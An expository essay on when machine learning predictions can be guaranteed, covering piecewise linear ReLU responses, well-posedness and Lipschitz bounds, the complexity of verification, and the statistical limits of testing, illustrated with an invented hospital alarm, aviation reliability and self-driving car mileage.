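# Guarantees on machine learning predictions from a well-defined input-output response

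## Models as functions, and two ways to know what they will do

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a patient's measurements or a photograph, into an output, such as a risk score or a label. Its developers choose only the general form of the rule that connects the two. That form contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Anyone who relies on the model needs a reason to believe its outputs will be acceptable on inputs nobody has tried.

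The usual reason to trust a model's predictions is its track record. In empirical validation, the developers keep some cases aside, run the model on them and count how often it is right. A less common reason is a proof about the model itself. If an analyst knows how the output responds to the input, precisely enough to reason about whole ranges of inputs at once, the analyst can prove what the model will and will not do within those ranges. Such a proof provides a guarantee, which is a statement about the model's outputs that follows from stated assumptions. Some guarantees cover every input in a set, and others hold with a stated probability.

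### Trained models as functions

After training, a model's weights stay fixed unless the developers retrain it. The model is then a function with one output for each admissible input, although real systems fit this description only under certain conditions. The whole mapping from inputs to outputs is the model's response function.

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a function of this kind that ran on live hospital data. It takes 97 inputs, including age, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory values and the time of day, and returns a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It computes the score with a large collection of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Older warning scores are functions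 too, but some are simple enough for a nurse to add up by hand, and anyone can see how each reading changes the total. A simpler function can also predict better than a more complex one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared several scores on 362,926 patient encounters. A machine learning model called eCART did best, but a score that needs no computer beat two other AI systems.

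Much of the research on proving things about trained models concerns neural networks. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a network as a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. A common choice, and a convenient one for analysis, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

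ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive total passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. So a ReLU network contains nothing but weighted sums and on-off switches.

A classification network usually outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the top two scores. If those scores are 4.1 and 4.0, a small change in either can flip the prediction, whereas scores of 9 and 2 would need a large change. With only two classes, the network needs just one score, and the prediction depends on whether it is above a threshold.

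### An invented hospital alarm

The following alarm is invented, and small enough to check by hand. It takes two readings from a patient, x1 and x2, each rescaled so that 0 is normal and 1 is as abnormal as the monitor can register. Two ReLU units feed one score:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- s = h1 − 1.5 h2 − 1

The alarm sounds if s is above 0.

For a patient at (x1, x2) = (0.4, 0.9), the readings sum to 1.3, so h1 = 1.3. The difference x1 − x2 is −0.5, so h2 = 0. That gives s = 1.3 − 0 − 1 = 0.3, and the alarm sounds. If silence counts as a class with a fixed score of 0, the margin is also 0.3.

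Swapping the readings to (0.9, 0.4) leaves the sum at 1.3 but changes the difference to 0.5, so h2 = 0.5. The score drops to 1.3 − 0.75 − 1 = −0.45, and the alarm stays silent.

The unit h2 causes this, and it has only two states. When x1 is below x2 the unit is off, and the score is

s = x1 + x2 − 1.

Otherwise h2 = x1 − x2, and the score is

s = (x1 + x2) − 1.5 (x1 − x2) − 1 = −0.5 x1 + 2.5 x2 − 1.

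The unit h1 adds no cases, because two readings between 0 and 1 never sum to less than 0. The response function therefore has two flat pieces. They meet along the line x1 = x2, where both formulas give 2 x1 − 1, so the score never jumps.

Every ReLU network computes a continuous, piecewise linear function, as *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) explains. The input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Fixing which units are on, replacing the others by 0 and multiplying out what remains gives the formula for a region. The paper works through an example with two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three units each. Only seven of the 64 possible on/off settings of the six units ever occur, and the network computes max(−y,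 min(0, −x)).

Many questions about a model concern inputs close to one another, so we need a way to measure distance. Bollig uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the size of the change in each input value. Between patients at (0.4, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.7), it is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The straight-line distance is about 0.22, and a third common measure, which counts only the largest single change, gives 0.2. The inputs within 0.2 of a patient form a diamond under the Manhattan distance, a disc under the straight-line distance and a square under the largest-change measure, so a proof that covers only the diamond does not cover the corners of the square.

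### Training cases and test cases

Churpek and colleagues fitted eCARTv5 to a training set of 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals in Illinois. They then measured its performance on two test sets, one of 1,769,461 admissions at 21 hospitals in four other states and one of 205,946 further admissions there, for which they computed the scores live. In the larger test set, 51.8% of the scores computed in the day before a deterioration reached the threshold for moderate risk, and 9.0% of all the scores that reached it preceded a deterioration. Figures like these make up a track record, and they supported the system's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration.

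Test data must be kept strictly separate from development data. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reserves the word "test" for data that play no role in developing the model. Performance on the training set doesn't count as a test because the model's weights have already been fitted to those cases. Developers often use a third batch, the validation set, to choose between versions of a model, which makes it development data too. Baygin and colleagues also say that test cases should be new in the same way that future cases will be. If a model is meant for new patients, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent cases.

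The number that comes out of a test is an average. For a model f and N test cases, each with an input xᵢ and a true answer yᵢ, it is

test error = (1/N) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss measures how wrong a single output is, for instance 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when this average is a fair estimate of the expected error, meaning the average over endless new cases from the same source. It is enough that the test cases are independent of the model, that they are independent draws from one fixed population, and that there are plenty of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

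### Believing that the alarm will sound

Suppose ward staff want to know whether the hypothetical alarm will sound for patients with x1 of at least 0.4 and x2 of at least 0.7. They can check the records for such patients. If the alarm sounded for all 200 of them, that is good evidence that it will sound for similar patients, though the strength of the evidence depends on how many patients are in the records and how closely the new patients resemble them.

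They can also use the two formulas. Where x1 is below x2, the score is x1 + x2 − 1, which is at least 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.1. Elsewhere it is −0.5 x1 + 2.5 x2 − 1, which is smallest when x1 is as large and x2 as small as possible, at (1, 0.7), where it equals 0.25. Both values are above 0, so the alarm sounds for every patient in the range, including those with combinations of readings that no hospital has recorded.

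The same arithmetic can refute a belief that is consistent with the records. Suppose the staff think that the alarm sounds whenever the two readings add up to 1.2 or more. If x1 was below x2 for all their past patients, the records would contain no exceptions, because every patient whose readings added up to at least 1.2 would have had a score of at least 0.2. The patient at (0.9, 0.4) is a counterexample, since the readings add up to 1.3 but the alarm does not sound.

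Trained weights are rarely as simple as the alarm's. Bollig compares two networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One has only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and a patient reader can tell that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. Its output is close to the larger input in three trials, with 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). But at (−5, −5) all three units give 0, so the output is just the final bias, 0.07. A reader could not predict this from the three trials but could find it within a minute by examining the weights.

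Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a specified region. They also call standard testing "fundamentally insufficient" for self-driving cars, avionics and medical diagnosis, a much stronger claim that doesn't follow from this difference alone. The proof about the alarm shows that s is above 0 for certain readings. It can't show whether patients with those readings are in danger, because the formulas contain no information about that.

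### When a mistake is expensive

How much this matters depends on what happens when the model is wrong. A bad film recommendation wastes someone's evening. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for AI alignment methods that mirror human reasoning, uses roughly this test in its survey questions to separate low from high stakes. It describes a high-stakes situation as one where a mistake will dramatically affect people's lives or wellbeing.

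Whether a loss can be recovered matters as well as its size, since some large losses can be. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) focuses on errors that are irrecoverable. In its example, a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. According to the paper, nearly all of learning theory assumes that a system can recover from any error, which makes it acceptable for a learning algorithm to try everything.

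It also matters who bears the loss. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law, reflects this. It imposes duties on developers of automated decision systems from 1 January 2027, and covers "consequential" decisions about an individual's access to such things as education, work, housing, credit, insurance and health care, but not low-stakes and routine decisions such as scheduling.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm to a particular person and is hard to reverse. The invented alarm would make such decisions. If it misses a patient's decline, its good average over everyone else doesn't help that patient. This is the main reason someone might want a proof about patients of that kind in addition to a test score.

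The proof about the alarm took only a few lines of arithmetic because the alarm's response has two pieces. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the pieces is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer of ReLU units. With two such layers, even deciding whether there is more than one piece is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. These results don't rule out useful proofs, because an analyst can sometimes prove something useful without listing every piece. They leave open when a guarantee is possible for a model in practical use, and how much it would help the person affected by the model's decision.

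## What it means for a response to be well defined

The proof about the invented alarm relied on several properties of its response at once. Each pair of readings gives one score, the readings lie between 0 and 1, anyone can read the weights, the score changes gradually, and a few lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many patients. People often mean all of this when they call a model's response well defined, but a model can have some of these properties and lack others. For a response function f, the five conditions are:

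- One output per input: whenever the model receives an admissible input x, it gives the same output f(x).
- A stated domain: someone has laid down the set of admissible inputs, and f(x) exists for every x in it.
- A written rule: someone holds a finite description, such as code and weights, that fixes f(x) for the whole domain.
- Regularity: something limits how the output changes as the input moves. The response may be continuous, have a bounded slope or keep a fixed direction.
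- Analysability: for a given kind of property, someone can work out at a feasible cost whether it holds over whole sets of inputs.

In mathematics, a function is well defined if it has exactly one output for every input in a stated domain, but engineers and regulators who ask for a well-defined response usually want more.

### Hadamard's correctly set problems

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard similarly asked when the equations of physics give a well-defined answer. In *Four Lectures on Mathematics*, Hadamard (1915) called a problem "correctly set" if it has one and only one solution. One of his examples was Laplace's equation, which describes, among other things, the steady temperature inside a solid. The temperature across the whole surface determines the temperature everywhere inside. But if someone instead measures both the temperature and its rate of change on one part of the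 surface, there is usually no solution, and when there is one, a tiny change in the measurements can alter it completely. Hadamard concluded that such problems "can have no meaning in their applications".

Textbooks now call a problem well posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. Benning and Burger (2018), in *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems*, note that mathematicians usually credit all three conditions to Hadamard, although he did not clearly formulate the last. This matches the lectures, where he used sensitivity as a reason to reject a problem but left it out of the definition. *Hadamard, Jacques* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, traces his concern about sensitivity to his earlier work, from 1898, on curved surfaces, where the slightest change in a curve's starting direction could change its whole course.

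Finding a trained model's output for a given input is a problem of the same form. The response is well defined if the output exists and is unique, and continuous dependence on the input is a kind of regularity. Hadamard's conditions don't require the response to have a written rule or to be analysable.

Continuous dependence is also a weak requirement. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have one solution, (1, 1), but changing the last number to 2.0002 moves it to (0, 2). The problem is well posed, yet it magnifies a change in the data ten thousandfold. Li (2026), in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, measures this magnification with the condition number, an upper bound on how much a relative error in the data can grow. For these equations it is about 40,000. Li calls problems with a very large condition number practically ill-posed.

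Hadamard believed that problems from physical reality ought to be well posed. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) describes how scientists gave up that belief once they took up problems such as working out an object's interior from measurements taken outside it. These problems usually violate at least one of the three conditions. Mathematicians instead solve a nearby problem that is stable, which gives a slightly different answer.

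### One output for every input

An ordinary network always produces an output, because the computer works through the layers and stops. Equilibrium networks are different. Such a network defines its output by an equation with the unknown on both sides, and *Implicit Deep Learning* (2019) warns that the equation may have no solution, let alone a unique one. A single unit is enough to show the problem. Let x be the input, w a weight and z the output, with

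z = ReLU(w z + x).

If w = 2 and x = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 satisfy the equation. If w = 2 and x = 1, no value of z does, because the right side is always larger than z. If w = 0.5, every input has exactly one solution, which is 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise.

A computer can look for a solution by guessing z and repeatedly applying the right side of the equation. With w = 2 and x = −1, a guess of 0.9 leads to 0, while a guess of 1 stays at 1, so the output depends on the guess even though the weights and input are the same. *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) raises this as a problem for stability and reproducibility. *Positive concave deep equilibrium models* (2024) avoids it by requiring exactly one solution per input, so that the choice of numerical method doesn't affect the output. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021)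 calls an equilibrium network well-posed if it meets the same condition, and treats a limit on its slope as a further step.

Training can have many solutions even when each trained model gives only one output per input. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* (2026) treats learning as a map from a dataset to the set of models that fit it equally well. Two alarms trained on the same records could therefore disagree about a patient. A guarantee covers one set of weights, so someone has to prove it again after retraining.

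The domain has to be defined as carefully as the output. The two formulas for the invented alarm hold only because both readings lie between 0 and 1. If a faulty sensor sends (−1, 0), both units give 0 and the score is −1, whereas the formula x1 + x2 − 1 gives −2. Designers have to decide whether the system rejects impossible or missing readings, replaces them or passes them on. Otherwise a proof may not cover the inputs that a faulty sensor produces.

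### Limits on how the output changes

Continuity rules out jumps. A bounded slope is a stronger condition, and the Lipschitz constant measures it. This is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs in the domain. On one piece of the alarm's response, the score has slopes of 1 and 1 in the two readings, and on the other it has slopes of −0.5 and 2.5. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 2.5 under the Manhattan distance, about 2.55 under the straight-line distance and 3 under the largest-change measure.

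A response is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. The alarm's score is monotonic in x2 but not in x1, because of the slope of −0.5. Monotonicity and a small Lipschitz constant don't imply each other, since a monotonic response can still jump and a response with a small Lipschitz constant can go up and down.

The score can have a bounded slope, but the decision cannot, because the alarm switches abruptly from silence to sound as s passes 0. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every classifier with more than one answer jumps in this way, so researchers who call a classifier Lipschitz mean that its scores are Lipschitz.

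Regularity also depends on the domain. The slope of x² is at most 20 for x between 0 and 10, but it is unbounded over all numbers. Brau and colleagues explain that the slope of attention layers, which language models use to relate the words in a text, is also unbounded because these layers in effect multiply the input by itself. Restricting the domain to inputs of limited size bounds the slope, but the bound may be far too large to be useful.

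Standard feed-forward networks without attention have a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training doesn't give its value. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) computed a lower limit from the steepest slope at the training points and an upper limit by multiplying the constants of the individual layers. For a toy classifier with two inputs, the limits were 135.8 and 389.1, and the steepest slope found in a search over a million points was 144.2. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, the limits were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Training also makes networks steeper, and in a network with 256 units in its hidden layer, both limits grew more than sixtyfold.

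Khromov and Singh argue that, near realistic data, the lower limit is much closer than the upper limit to the steepest slope. They have good evidence for this. When they searched among mixtures of the 1,000 steepest images for a related network, the slopes did not double. But a guarantee must allow for the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, including places nobody sampled, so it must use the upper limit.

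### A formula that resists analysis

Someone who has every weight of a network may still be unable to calculate its Lipschitz constant. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that finding the exact value is NP-hard even with a single layer of ReLU units. With two such layers, it is NP-hard even to get within any fixed multiple of the true value. Even for deep ReLU networks with just one input, *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that no fast method can always come within about 5%, unless P = NP. Each successive layer can fold the number line again, which can double the number of linear pieces of the network's function.

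The difficulty of analysing a network also depends on what one wants to compute and how one measures distance. In an input-convex network, developers restrict the weights so that the response is bowl-shaped. In *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) report that a computer can quickly find the lowest output of such a network, and also its Lipschitz constant under the Manhattan distance. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove that under the straight-line distance, deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even with one layer of ReLU units. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. All of these are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be easier to analyse.

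The table applies the five conditions to some contrasting cases.

| Case | One output per input | Domain | Written rule | Regularity | Analysability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | Yes | Any stated range of numbers | Yes, one weight per input plus a constant | Constant slope and fixed direction | Easy for most questions about ranges |
| Lookup table | Yes | The listed inputs only | Yes, the table itself | None needed; neighbouring entries can differ freely | Easy if the table is short enough to check in full |
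| Cryptographic hash | Yes | Any message up to a maximum length | Yes, and public | None of use | Almost none, by design |
| Ordinary ReLU network | Yes | Any numbers, unless the designers set limits | Yes, for whoever has the weights | Continuous, with a finite but unknown and usually large Lipschitz constant | Depends on the network and the question |
| Model that samples its answer | No, but one distribution per input | Usually any text up to a maximum length | Yes, for whoever has the weights and the sampling method | Depends on how the distribution changes with the input | Only for statements about probabilities, and hard for large models |

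A cryptographic hash turns a message into a short fingerprint, which people use to check that nobody has altered a file. The procedure for SHA-256, a common hash, is public, and every correct implementation gives the same result. Changing one letter of the message flips about half of the fingerprint's 256 bits. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of a single message almost instantly, but nobody knows a way to find out whether any of 2¹⁰⁰ messages has a fingerprint starting with 120 zeros that is much better than trying them. The remaining guarantees are trivial, such as the fingerprint's fixed length.

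A lookup table can be just as irregular and still be easy to analyse. If it has 10,000 entries, a computer can check all of them in a moment. Checking every entry becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The hospital score eCARTv5 has 97 inputs, and a table with only ten levels for each would need 10⁹⁷ entries.

Many language models produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, drawing one at random and repeating. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a fixed function from an input text to a probability distribution over outputs. In its example, a recipe continues with "eggs" with probability 0.500 and with "butter" with probability 0.499. Two people who enter the same recipe will often get different words, although the distribution is the same for both. A guarantee can still apply to the distribution.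 Suppose someone proves that the probability of a harmful answer is at most 0.001 for every question in some set. Over 1,000 independent answers, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Robust and certifiable

Brau and colleagues call a classifier robust at an input if no change below a stated size alters the predicted class. They call it certifiable if a program can take an input and return a distance within which the class provably stays the same. A classifier can be robust at an input even if no one can establish that it is. They stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent.

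A network trained on heavily distorted copies of its examples may be hard to fool even if we have no way to prove it. A linear classifier can be easy to fool, but we can calculate exactly how small a change would do it. Suppose an alarm sounds if x1 + x2 − 1 is above 0, and a patient's readings are (0.50, 0.51). The straight-line distance to the threshold is exactly 0.01/√2, or about 0.007. This one-line certificate shows that a tiny change in the readings could silence the alarm.

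The independence holds only if we take computation and usefulness into account. Taken literally, the formal definition requires only a program that returns some distance above zero. Most ordinary feed-forward networks meet it, because the product of their layers' constants yields a valid but tiny distance. A complete verifier, a program that can decide every question of this kind, could find a larger one by trying different distances, but this is far too slow for a large network. A robust network is uncertifiable in practice when a certificate large enough to be useful would take too much computation.

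### Properties that are easy to confuse with a well-defined response

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, but its response need not be regular or analysable, as the hash shows.

A person can follow the workings of an interpretable model. Interpretability often makes analysis easier, but a computer can prove a property of a network that nobody understands. A programmer can follow every step of SHA-256 and still be unable to say anything useful about its outputs over a large set of messages. People may also want interpretable models for other reasons, such as to contest a decision.

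Accuracy depends on the world as well as on the function. An alarm that never sounds has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is trivial to analyse, but it misses every patient in danger. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022) makes a similar point about software that reconstructs images from measurements, where stability "can be quite meaningless" without further conditions. Certificates don't guarantee accuracy either. If a classifier makes a wrong prediction for one patient, a certificate guarantees that it makes the same prediction for patients with nearly the same readings.

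A risk score is calibrated if, for instance, about 20% of the patients with a score of 20% deteriorate. Calibration depends on the patients as well as the response function. If a hospital with sicker patients adopts the score, it may no longer be calibrated, even though its response function has not changed.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines predictability more specifically, as the extent to which someone can anticipate how well or how safely a system will perform. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a simple rule predicts when to avoid using them. For two others, no simple rule seems to work. Zhou and colleagues measure unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor from a chosen family can achieve on a limited budget,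 so a system that always fails counts as perfectly predictable.

A predictor of this kind forecasts whether the output will be good. It can use facts that the system never receives, and it doesn't require anyone to know the weights, so a system can be predictable without having an analysable response. Conversely, the invented alarm's response is completely known, but nobody can tell from the formulas which patients it will fail. Zhou and colleagues consider full verification no longer feasible for many AI systems, especially general-purpose ones, and argue that good predictions can make even an unreliable system useful. That is plausible for a car whose owner can leave it at home in fog. But when a predictor learns from past cases, its forecasts are a more detailed form of empirical validation, and they depend on new cases resembling the old ones.

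### What a guarantee needs

Every guarantee about a model's outputs needs a stated domain, because a claim about every input has no definite meaning until the set of inputs is specified. The model must also have one output for each input, or one distribution for each input if the guarantee concerns probabilities. Finally, it must be possible to analyse the response, but only for the property being guaranteed.

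A guarantee doesn't always require the whole written rule. If a few lines of code replace any score below 0 with 0 and any score above 100 with 100, anyone who reads them can guarantee a result between 0 and 100, whatever the model does. Brau and colleagues also describe randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier by adding random noise to the input many times and taking a majority vote of the original model's predictions. It treats the original model as a black box, and its guarantees hold with a stated probability. In both cases the analyst has a proven fact about every input in the set while knowing little or nothing about the weights.

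A short lookup table doesn't need regularity because it can be checked case by case. When a domain is too large for that, a proof usually depends on regularity, since a known limit on the slope lets a calculation at one input cover its neighbours. The limit has to be small enough to be informative. ResNet50 has a finite Lipschitz constant, but knowing this is of almost no use because the upper limit on it is far above any slope that Khromov and Singh observed.

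A formula alone is not enough to guarantee a model's predictions. If a company publishes its model's weights, outsiders can attempt a proof, but they may still be unable to prove what they want.

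## What testing and statistical guarantees can show

Few trained models allow a proof as short as the one for the invented alarm. Users of many models have only a clean record to rely on, like the alarm's record on 200 past patients. Statistics can quantify how much assurance such a record gives.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

Let p be the model's failure rate, the share of all the cases it will meet on which it fails. If the test cases are independent draws from the same source, each one has a chance of 1 − p of going well, and the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would give the model less than a 5% chance of such a record. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. It solves

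(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for small trials of new treatments.

The limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. The approximation works well for more than 30 cases.

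For the 200 patients, the limit is 1.5%. For 1,000 cases without a failure it is 0.3%, so a hospital that has watched a model handle 1,000 patients without a mistake still can't rule out three failures per 1,000. One failure among the 1,000 would raise the limit to about 0.47%. By the same rule, a tester needs about 3 billion cases without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion, which would take 95 years at one case per second.

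The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. Calculating that probability requires a belief about the failure rate before the test, and the result depends on that belief.

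### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight (10⁻⁹ per hour). They calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so on those figures the requirement isn't excessive.

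In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by running the software. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so waiting for one failure would take about 1,141,550 years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. A good estimate would also require more than one failure.

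Fixing faults as testers find them would probably take far too long to make a program meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from such fixes, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one hardly improves the program. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

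Another approach is to have several systems vote. Three models that each fail on one case in 1,000 would all fail together on one case in a billion if their failures were independent, but both papers reject that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The same objection applies to neural networks trained on the same examples.

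Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem through belief. Suppose an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On one standard way of representing ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. An even chance of lasting a further billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach the conclusion sooner, but most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs. In one of their examples, someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in that median before testing starts.

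Past success with similar products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has met its target in all n earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next project meets its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of missing the target.

These arguments don't apply equally to every model. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them fast. In their example, with one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the wait for a failure falls from more than a million years to 1.32 years. Many prediction models are like this. A hospital score may run a few times a day for each patient, while a computer can calculate millions of scores overnight. Testing is limited instead by the number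 of patients whose outcomes are known. Butler and Finelli also note that a tester must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Simulation shifts the doubt in much the same way, to whether the simulated conditions and the program that marks the answers are right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their argument after 20 years and found its main message still valid, although cheap computers had made far longer tests possible. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit to what anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

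Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument assumes that continuity is of no use in validating software, because the responses of digital systems can generally jump. An engineer who tests a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry can infer that it will bear less, but most software may handle a difficult input and still fail on an easier one. A trained model is an exception if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), a study of steering networks in simulation, similarly attributes the weakness of test cases to their finite number.

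Littlewood and Strigini did not expect proofs to solve the problem either, because proofs can contain errors and concern a description of the product and its surroundings. In 1993 they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

### Test driving

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses these calculations to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the report's figure of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

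This is the most favourable case. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and a regulator may want to know that they are safer than human drivers, which takes much longer to show than that they are no less safe. The table gives the miles needed, as calculated by Kalra and Paddock, at 95% confidence. The mileage in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

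| What the test is to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If autonomous cars had a death rate only 5% lower than that of human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show the difference. Kalra and Paddock add that the human rate used for comparison changes over time. In 1994, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

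Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the figure in the table's first row, listing 271.3 million driverless miles across five areas up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction that works out at about 3 crashes instead of about 58. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police.

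The record on deaths is much weaker evidence because it includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. Even if this were the only death in the record, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human figure of 1.09. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The fleet covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the 11 billion miles in the last row would take more than 50 years.

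Kalra and Paddock were right about deaths, and their table shows why evidence about injuries has been easier to gather. Their main conclusion was that developers could not complete these tests before releasing the cars, so they recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence arrives. Waymo gathered much of its evidence by running a taxi service, which exposed other road users to the cars while the evidence was still limited. That exposure may be reasonable for a service that starts small with trained staff watching it, but it is harder to accept if the first failures would be catastrophic.

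### Evidence from before the test

Developers have some evidence about a car before they test it on the road. In a reply to RAND, Zhao and colleagues worked out how much this evidence can shorten the test. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a modest belief that an assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car is already 100 times safer than a human driver.

Such a belief doesn't specify how likely each possible death rate is, so Zhao and colleagues prove which distribution of belief is least favourable to the car and use that one. If there have been no deaths, this distribution puts a 90% probability on one hundredth of the human rate and 10% on a rate just above the human one. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver start at 9 to 1. A car at the human rate has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at one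 hundredth of that rate has a 99% chance. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds, to the 19 to 1 required for 95% confidence.

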